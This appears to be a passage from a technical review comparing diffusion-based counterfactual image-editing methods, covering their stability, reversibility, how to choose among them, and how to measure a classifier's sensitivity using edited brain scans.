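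An output counted as unstable if its LPIPS distance from the original exceeded 0.30. A fixed limit favours a method that makes smaller changes. But when Vishnubhatla and colleagues set the limit at three times each method's median distance, inversion still had 9 unstable outputs and the direct method had none.

The null-edit proof does not cover the edit-then-undo result, although they present it as a case of that proof. The undo starts from a scan with enlarged ventricles and requests the original volume, so the old and new conditions differ and the velocity difference need not be zero. If the proof applied, the distance would be 0.0223 instead of 0.0470. The result is therefore an experimental finding about reversibility. The direct method also had less to undo, because it had made only about half of the requested change.

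That cannot explain the whole gap, though, because undoing the edit left inversion's scans further from the originals than the edit itself had.

### Choosing a method

A mask guided by the classifier's gradients is a good way to find out what the classifier responds to when the relevant feature is likely to be small, such as a mouth or a pacemaker. On the pacemaker task, FiRe flipped every prediction with an FID of 17.4, compared with 22.0 for MaskDiME. Inversion and the direct method need someone to choose an attribute first.

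The direct method suits edits to a chosen attribute when the rest of the image must not change, for instance when a doctor compares scans of one patient. Kulikov and colleagues warn that this strong preservation limits the method when an edit has to change a pose, the background or another large region. Inversion is better if the change has to reach a particular size, or if the direct method barely produces the attribute, but its outputs then need checking for unstable cases.

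The size of the change matters when the edited images are used to test another model. Suppose a dementia classifier's score rises by 0.1 after a request to enlarge the ventricles by 50,000 mm³. If the edit achieved only 47% of that, the classifier responded to about 23,500 mm³, and its sensitivity is roughly twice what the requested change would suggest. Sensitivity should therefore be calculated from the change measured in the generated scan.
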